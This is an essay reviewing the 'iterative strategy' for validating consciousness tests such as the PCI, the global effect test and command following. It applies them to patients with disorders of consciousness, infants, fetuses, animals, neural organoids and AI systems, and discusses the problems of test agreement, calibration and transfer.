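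The global effect test, which Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues introduced in 2009, uses sounds in groups of five. Most groups have four identical sounds followed by a different one, but occasionally all five are the same. These rare groups contain no change in sound, so only a brain that has learned the larger pattern can detect the exception. A late, widespread brain response to the rare groups counts as a pass. Healthy volunteers showed this response only when they paid attention and noticed the rare groups. Among eight patients who could not communicate, the response appeared only in some of those who showed other signs of consciousness.

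Later results have been less clear. *Illuminating consciousness* cites reports that the P300, a brain wave closely related to this late response, sometimes gives false positives and can occur even in coma. Conscious people can also fail the test because they don't notice the pattern.

### Whether the tests agree

The iterative strategy requires researchers to give several tests to the same people. The most discouraging result so far comes from the 122 patients whom Bodien and colleagues tested with both fMRI and EEG for the ability to follow commands. They measured agreement between the two methods with the kappa coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.02 to 0.04.

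Both methods may still be useful, because tests that miss many conscious patients can agree poorly even when every pass is correct. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of 100 patients are conscious, that each method detects 30% of them independently of the other, and that neither gives false positives. Kappa would be only about 0.08. Changes in patients' alertness, and the use of different tasks for the two methods at some centres, could also reduce agreement. But even if low sensitivity explains the poor agreement, the tests still lack the support that good agreement would have given them.

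The PCI has done somewhat better. Researchers compared it with a computer model that estimates the probability of consciousness from EEG recordings while patients listen to sound patterns. The two methods classified all the patients with UWS and all those who had emerged from MCS consistently, but were less consistent for patients in MCS. Even so, higher PCI values tended to go with higher estimated probabilities. The strategy needs this kind of evidence, since one method uses a magnetic pulse and the other uses sounds.

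Manasova, Belloli and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal multicentre investigation of diagnostic and prognostic markers in disorders of consciousness*, compared six kinds of brain measurement in about 400 patients in France, Germany and Italy, though few patients had all six. They trained a computer model on each kind of measurement to distinguish UWS from MCS. Combining more kinds of measurement improved the results. The models disagreed more about patients in MCS than about those with UWS, and more about patients who later improved than about those who did not. Disagreement may therefore reflect a brain that has recovered some functions but not others, as well as errors in the tests. (One of the senior authors, Jacobo Sitt, co-founded a company that develops medical uses of EEG.)

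These models learned from bedside diagnoses, so their accuracy measures how well they reproduce doctors' judgements. If a model detected hidden consciousness in a patient diagnosed with UWS, that result would count as an error.

Bayne and colleagues' best evidence of agreement between tests comes from measures of brain complexity. Several such measures, based on different ways of recording and analysing brain activity, fall in dreamless sleep, under many anaesthetics and in coma, and remain high in states such as dreaming. They take this as a sign that treating consciousness as a natural kind may already be producing results. The range of conditions is impressive, because sleep, drugs and injury affect the brain in different ways. But the measures resemble one another, so they may share errors. The evidence would be more persuasive if complexity measures also agreed with tests of a different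 type, such as command following, in the patients whose consciousness is in doubt.

### What recovery can validate

Researchers often check a test by following patients to see who recovers. Every unresponsive patient who passed the sniff test regained consciousness during the four-year study, according to the Weizmann Institute (2020), where some of the researchers worked. Failing was much less informative, since 37.5% of the unresponsive patients who later recovered had not responded to the odours. Results for command following are similar. *Assessing brain-muscle networks during motor imagery to detect covert command-following* describes a study in which 16 of 104 unresponsive patients showed an EEG response to instructions to move their hands, and these patients had better long-term outcomes than the others.

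But patients who later recover may have been unconscious when tested, and a sniff response might show only that the circuits needed for recovery have survived. Manasova and colleagues found that measures that diagnose equally well can differ in how well they predict recovery. EEG recorded during a sound-pattern task had a balanced accuracy of 0.69 for the current diagnosis but only 0.55 for later improvement, where guessing scores 0.5. Scans of the brain's wiring scored 0.69 for diagnosis and 0.74 for improvement, the best prediction of any measure. The wiring changes slowly, so it is unlikely to show whether someone is conscious at a given moment.

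Conversely, a conscious patient may never recover. The patient may die of an infection, remain paralysed, or die after doctors withdraw life support because of poor test results, which would make a wrong prediction look correct. In Moscow, Sinitsyn and colleagues had six-month outcomes for three patients with UWS whose PCI was above the cut-off. One had progressed to MCS and two had not improved. Those two patients' results may have been false positives, or the patients may have been conscious throughout.

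Recovery is therefore useful for choosing which patients to treat intensively, and it adds some support to a test that other evidence already supports. Recovered patients can be asked what they remember, but severe brain injury often disrupts memory, so patients may have had experiences during a period they don't remember.

### Infants and fetuses

Infants cannot understand the plot of a film or follow instructions to imagine tennis. The sniff test and the global effect test are easier to adapt because they require no language. Researchers could in principle measure the PCI in infants too, but in 2023 Joel Frohlich and colleagues proposed replacing the magnetic pulse with a sound, a flash or a smell and measuring the complexity of the brain's response.

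Some theorists hold that consciousness requires cognitive abilities that children lack before their first birthday. In *Consciousness in the cradle*, a 2023 review, Bayne, Frohlich and three colleagues argued that the evidence favours an earlier start, at or soon after birth and perhaps in the last months of pregnancy. They relied on markers of consciousness from research on adults, including the organisation of large brain networks, attention, the combining of information from different senses, and responses to breaks in sound patterns.

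Julia Moser, a co-author, led a study of fetal responses to such patterns, published in 2021. Her team played tones to 56 fetuses between weeks 25 and 40 of pregnancy and measured their brains' magnetic fields from outside the mother's body. The fetuses showed signs of learning the larger pattern, but did so reliably only after week 35. Moser and colleagues took this as support for conscious processing in the last weeks before birth.

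That conclusion depends on the global effect indicating the same thing in a fetus as in an adult. Fetuses spend most of their time in sleep-like states, and in adults the late response to a broken pattern disappears during sleep. Either the fetuses who responded were in some way more awake than sleeping adults, or their brains registered the pattern through a process that can occur in adults without consciousness. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

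Sid Kouider and colleagues looked for a different adult marker in 2013. When adults see a briefly flashed picture, a late brain response appears abruptly once the picture is visible enough to report. They flashed faces at 80 infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months and found a similar threshold in every age group. The response began about 300 milliseconds after the picture in adults, but after about 750 milliseconds in the older infants and about 900 in the youngest, in whom it was also weak. An experimenter who looked for the response only when it occurs in adults would have missed it and concluded that the infants saw nothing.

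In 2024 Henry Taylor, whose two-kinds scenario appeared earlier, and the psychologist Andrew Bremner questioned whether markers drawn from adults can be trusted in infants. Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues (2024) replied in the same journal with *Infants and markers*, a letter that discusses the PCI and the sniff test, among other things. The question is hard for the strategy because markers that occur together in adults develop at different ages. A baby may respond to broken sound patterns before birth, but will not obey a spoken request until around the first birthday. If the two markers give different results in a newborn, we cannot tell from the adult data which one to trust.

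Frohlich, Moser and colleagues expected the complexity of brain responses to sound to increase as fetuses and newborns matured, but in a study published in 2024 they found that it decreased. By the adult standard, this would suggest that babies become less conscious as they develop, which hardly anyone believes. Complexity in an immature brain probably reflects, in part, something else, such as how precisely its circuits respond. The adult complexity cut-off of 0.31 therefore has no established meaning for newborns.

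This is a reason to recalibrate the markers rather than abandon them. Researchers can compare the same infant awake and in deep sleep, and check whether complexity, the sniff response and the response to broken patterns change together. This comparison does not require an adult cut-off, but it still assumes that infants are more conscious awake than in deep sleep.

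## Testing animals, neural organoids and AI systems

Infants will eventually be able to report their experiences, but animals and neural organoids never will. AI systems can produce reports, but researchers disagree about how much evidence of consciousness those reports provide. The less a population resembles healthy adults, the more a test depends on the assumption that it measures the same thing in both.

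### Unlimited associative learning

Only one of the review's seven examples was designed for animals. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka proposed that an animal is conscious if it is capable of unlimited associative learning. An animal with this ability can learn that a new combination of features, such as a colour, pattern and smell, predicts something good or bad. It can learn this even if the outcome is delayed, reverse what it has learned if the outcome changes, and use what it has learned to learn more.

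In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) contrasts unlimited associative learning with the more limited learning of simpler animals. A sea hare can learn to withdraw its gills at a gentle prod if the prod is repeatedly paired with a shock, but it can form only a limited range of such associations. Bees can learn to pull a string to get sugar solution from behind a transparent barrier, and can learn skills by watching other bees. Many or all vertebrates, insects and crustaceans seem capable of unlimited associative learning, as do octopuses.

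Ginsburg and Jablonka began with seven attributes that they consider each necessary for consciousness and together sufficient for it. These include binding features into a unified whole, having positive and negative feelings, and distinguishing one's own body from its surroundings. They then used animal studies to argue that animals with all seven also show unlimited associative learning.

The test is therefore only as reliable as its list of attributes. One of these is that conscious information is available throughout the brain, but according to local recurrence theory, feedback loops within the sensory areas are enough for experience. Ginsburg and Jablonka also accept that simpler animals might be conscious, and that a robot that learned in this way might not be. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence against consciousness, and passing it is much weaker evidence of consciousness in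 a machine than in a bee.

### When to study animals

In *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals* (2024), Brown, Paul and Birch objected that unlimited associative learning is a theory, not a single test. According to the theory, one mechanism underlies a set of learning abilities and is enough for a minimal form of consciousness. If so, the abilities should occur together across species, and researchers can check this by testing each ability separately.

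Brown and colleagues also complained that the review omits nearly all the tests that researchers currently use on animals. They sort these tests into five groups:

- forms of learning linked to consciousness, such as learning across a time gap
- combining feelings with other information to make decisions
- signs of mental simulation, such as planning or remembering particular events
- behaviour that resembles a report, or that shows an animal monitoring its own knowledge
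- signs of dreaming, such as eye movements during sleep or, in octopuses, changes in skin colour.

Researchers can combine many of these tests with methods that separate conscious from unconscious processing. In an experiment that both sides of the exchange cite, Moshe Shay Ben-Haim and colleagues flashed a cue on one side of a screen before a target appeared on the other. People who consciously see the cue learn to expect the target on the opposite side, so they respond faster. If the cue is too faint or brief to see, it draws their attention to the wrong side and slows them down. Rhesus monkeys showed the same two patterns as people.

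Brown and colleagues want the first phase of validation to include a wide range of animals. Researchers can give many tests to many species at different ages, which makes it easier to see which tests agree. Brown and colleagues thought a table in the review implied that animals should be left until late. The table lists the PCI as potentially applicable to AI systems and xenobots (tiny synthetic organisms made from animal cells), but not to birds. It also makes covert command following look more promising for AI than for monkeys.

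In their reply, Bayne and colleagues said that the table shows where each test could be used, not how far each population is from healthy adults. The review had grouped our close animal relatives with infants and unresponsive patients as neighbouring populations, and had placed only organoids, xenobots and AI systems clearly further away. But the misreading is understandable, because the table's caption describes the populations as "divided into levels based on the provisional order of validation".

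Bayne and colleagues argued that their critics also need to rank systems. Critics who want to start with "a wide range" of animals have to decide which ones to leave out, unless they believe that even placozoans, tiny flat animals with no nerve cells, are conscious. Those who give healthy adults priority over everything else need a reason not to rank the rest as well, for example by placing monkeys above chatbots.

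Bayne and colleagues are right that the evidence has to start with humans. Researchers associate rapid-eye-movement sleep with experience only because people who wake from it report dreams. But the tests need not be tried on patients before animals. Healthy animals can take many tests that brain-injured patients cannot, so they may be the better population for finding out which tests agree.

### Neural organoids

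An organoid has no muscles, eyes or nose, so it would fail any behavioural test whether or not it was conscious. In a 2020 paper, Bayne, Seth and Massimini discussed the possibility of "islands of awareness", conscious systems cut off from both sensation and action. If an organoid were such an island, researchers could detect its consciousness only by measuring its internal activity.

One option is to stimulate the tissue and measure the complexity of its response, as the PCI does in patients. A complex response would suggest that different parts of the tissue interact somewhat as they do in a waking brain.

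Even so, a high score would be hard to interpret. The PCI is trusted because it has distinguished conscious from unconscious states in brains known to be capable of consciousness, but researchers do not know whether an organoid has that capacity at all. Organoids cannot report experiences to help researchers choose a cut-off, and the results from newborns show that adult standards can mislead in immature tissue.

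In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues connected flat cultures of human and mouse neurons to a simple version of the video game Pong. Electrodes signalled the position of the ball, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received predictable stimulation when they hit the ball and unpredictable stimulation when they missed, and their rallies became longer. The researchers called the cells sentient, meaning that they adapted to sensory input, which does not require felt experience. The result is evidence of learning, but of a much simpler kind than unlimited associative learning.

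### The AI consciousness test

Language models, by contrast, produce much humanlike behaviour that may have nothing to do with experience. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner designed the AI consciousness test to deal with this problem. The examiner asks the system whether it thinks of itself as more than its physical parts, and tests how well it grasps ideas such as swapping bodies, ghosts and reincarnation. In the most demanding version, the system must come up with such ideas unprompted. Schneider and Turner reason that these ideas come easily to beings that have conscious experiences.

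The reasoning fails if the system could have learned the ideas from people. Schneider and Turner's *Is Anyone Home?*, in Scientific American, therefore proposes "boxing in" the system by denying it internet access and any knowledge of consciousness or neuroscience until the test is over.

Today's language models do not meet this condition. *The Functionalist Case for Machine Consciousness*, a forum post, points out that they have been trained on vast amounts of text about consciousness and subjective experience. Disconnecting a trained model from the internet would not remove what it has already learned. Developers could train a new model on text that excludes philosophy and neuroscience, but novels would still describe feelings such as fear. The model would also need language to take the test, and ordinary language is full of words for seeing, wanting and hurting.

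In a comment on Daily Nous' *Which AI’s Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, Schneider says that passing the test is meant to be sufficient but not necessary for consciousness, and that the test belongs in a toolkit with others. A boxed-in system that fails could therefore still be conscious.

Nautilus' *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem* raises a different objection. The test is for people who doubt that fluent conversation shows consciousness, but it requires them to accept fluent conversation about particular topics as evidence. Few people are likely to doubt the first and accept the second. Those who think a system's inner workings matter will want to examine them directly.

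### Looking for indicators inside the system

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long, Tim Bayne and colleagues take that approach in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). They derive a list of indicators from several neuroscientific theories and check whether a system has each one. One indicator, from global workspace theory, is a workspace with limited capacity. Each indicator raises or lowers the probability that the system is conscious.

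A chatbot cannot pass this assessment just by talking about feelings. But the approach starts from theories, whereas the iterative strategy starts from tests and looks for agreement among them. The theory-based approach also assumes, as a working hypothesis, that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the computer is made of. The theories' vagueness about nonhuman systems is also a problem for this approach. As Schwitzgebel points out, many simple programs contain feedback loops, but few people think that a laptop becomes conscious when it runs one.

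In *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, Koch (2026) identifies two further problems. One is calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Nobody can check probabilities of AI consciousness this way, because no AI system's status is known independently. Koch's example is the model in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. Its median estimate of the probability that language models from 2024 were conscious was 8%, down from a starting value of 17%. These figures may follow correctly from the model's assumptions and still be far too high or too low.

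The other problem is that even if researchers had validated an indicator in adults, infants, patients and animals, they would still have to assume that it also indicates consciousness in a machine. That assumption would be justified if the right computation is enough for consciousness and the indicator shows that the machine performs the same computation, not merely something that resembles it.

*A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026) shows how even the statistics can go wrong when a human test is adapted for language models. In the original test, people hear a vowel at different volumes against background noise. Global workspace theory predicts that near the threshold of hearing, their brain responses will fall into two distinct groups instead of varying smoothly. In the version for language models, the model reads clues about an unnamed concept, and the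 number of clues replaces the volume.

Some concepts need more clues than others. With a given number of clues, the model's responses may therefore split into two groups only because some concepts have passed their thresholds and others have not. The statistical models from the human test do not allow for this. When van Rooyen applied them unchanged to 12,000 simulated datasets in which responses varied smoothly, they wrongly indicated two states in 989. Where the thresholds varied most, this error occurred in 651 out of 1,000 datasets.

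An adapted version made no such mistakes and detected two states in 599 of 600 simulated datasets that had them, although its uncertainty estimates were often too low. Simulations like these can expose a faulty procedure before anyone uses it on a machine. They cannot show that two states would indicate consciousness, and the test concerns access to information, not felt experience.

### Measuring the distance between populations

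The iterative strategy is supposed to transfer tests to new systems in small steps, but the 2024 review left open how to measure the size of those steps. Koch suggests comparing systems on at least three dimensions: what they are made of, how their parts influence one another, and how their activity unfolds over time. Organoids, neurons connected to computers, brain-inspired chips and detailed brain simulations differ from brains in different ways. Researchers could vary one dimension at a time and see whether a set of indicators still agree with one another. The case for transfer would be weaker if they stopped agreeing and would survive if they continued to agree, though continued agreement would not prove that any of the systems was conscious.

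Megan Peters, a co-author of the review, makes a related proposal in *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts* (2026). Researchers would state how similar they judge two populations to be, and in what respects. These judgements would determine how much a result in one population changes their beliefs about the other, and critics could challenge the judgements directly.

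A calculation with invented figures, not taken from Peters, shows how much depends on them. A pass on the command-following test described earlier raised the probability that a patient was conscious from 20% to 76%. Suppose that in a new population, either the test works just as well or 25% of systems pass whether or not they are conscious.

| Probability that the test still works | Likelihood ratio for a pass | Probability of consciousness after a pass |
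|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 76% |
| 90% | 5.8 | 59% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 32% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 22% |

A 10% doubt about transfer cuts the likelihood ratio by more than half.

Researchers also need to know which similarities matter. Mckilliam compares the problem to tasting one chilli from a bush and inferring that the others are equally hot. The inference is reasonable because the chillies grew on the same plant, but it would lose its support if someone had grafted another variety onto one side. Similarly, behaviour is evidence of consciousness only if similar mechanisms produce it. Mckilliam thinks the relevant mechanisms are cognitive, so a silicon chip could in principle have them, but merely behaving like a person would not be enough.

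In *Extrapolating other consciousnesses*, Negro and Mudrik reach a similar view about the form of the inference. Because similarity alone cannot show which differences are important, they recommend combining it with inference to the best explanation. They concede that science cannot yet settle the matter this way.

### What happens when the structure is an assumption

Chandaria and colleagues, who include Anil Seth, do not try to discover the structure of consciousness from test results. They take a proposed structure as an input and calculate what follows. Their model has five levels at which consciousness might depend on a system's organisation: behaviour, computation, physical cause and effect, the self-maintenance of a body, and interaction with an environment. For each level, the model estimates the probability that the system has what theories at that level require. The overall probability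 is a weighted average:

P(conscious) = sum over the five levels of (weight of the level × probability at that level).

The weights represent the probability that each level is the one that matters. Chandaria and colleagues illustrate the model with three invented assessments, two of current language models and one of a fly. An optimist credits the language models with most of the behavioural and computational indicators, but almost none at the other levels. A sceptic credits them only with passing conversational tests. In the third assessment, the fly has all the bodily indicators but few of the behavioural ones.

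| Assessment (invented) | Equal weights | 80% on behaviour and computation | 80% on body and environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, optimist | 0.397 | 0.793 | 0.099 |
| Language model, sceptic | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Fly | 0.913 | 0.841 | 0.976 |

Chandaria and colleagues warn that the spread from below 0.01 to about 0.8 shows how sensitive the answer is to assumptions and is not an established range for the probability that language models are conscious. The optimist's figure changes eightfold even though the evidence about the language model stays the same.

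In this model, evidence about a system does not change the weights. Under the iterative strategy it could, because a pattern of agreement among tests might favour one account of consciousness over another. Chandaria and colleagues consider the approaches complementary because researchers could use the iterative strategy to test the structure the model assumes.

### Would the strategy miss unfamiliar kinds of experience?

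Bayne and colleagues consider multiple realisability perhaps the most pressing objection to their strategy. If the same mental state can arise in physically or computationally different systems, consciousness in an octopus or a computer might belong to a different natural kind from consciousness in humans. A strategy that begins with human markers would favour tests for humanlike experience and could miss other kinds of consciousness.

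Bayne and colleagues offer three replies. One is that anyone who does not define consciousness as some observable ability has to start with agreed cases and work outward. This is a convincing defense of the starting point, but it doesn't show that the method will eventually work for every kind of conscious system.

Another reply is that researchers can set the worry aside until there is empirical evidence that consciousness involves more than one natural kind. But a method that looks for humanlike markers is poorly suited to finding such evidence. Schwitzgebel also sees reason to expect variety, since in a universe with at least 10²¹ stars it would be surprising if only Earth had conscious life, or if conscious life elsewhere shared the fine details of our neurons. He allows that evolution might always arrive at some crucial biological feature that computers lack.

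The remaining reply rests on the success of the brain complexity measures described earlier. But that success concerns states of the human brain, so it is weak evidence of how far the method will extend. For now, an octopus or AI system that fails tests derived from humans might lack consciousness or might have a form of it that the tests cannot detect.

### Whether the answers will come in time

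Schwitzgebel thinks the iterative strategy could work in the long run, and that it would be informative even if it found several kinds of consciousness instead of one. But he expects that long before then, many experts and ordinary people will be tempted to regard some AI systems as conscious. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years.

Bayne and colleagues do not require a test to be fully validated in humans and animals before it is tried on an AI system, so provisional results could come sooner. Those results would depend heavily on untested assumptions about whether the test transfers to AI. If Schwitzgebel is right about the timing, people will have to decide how to treat such systems without a test that can settle whether they are conscious.
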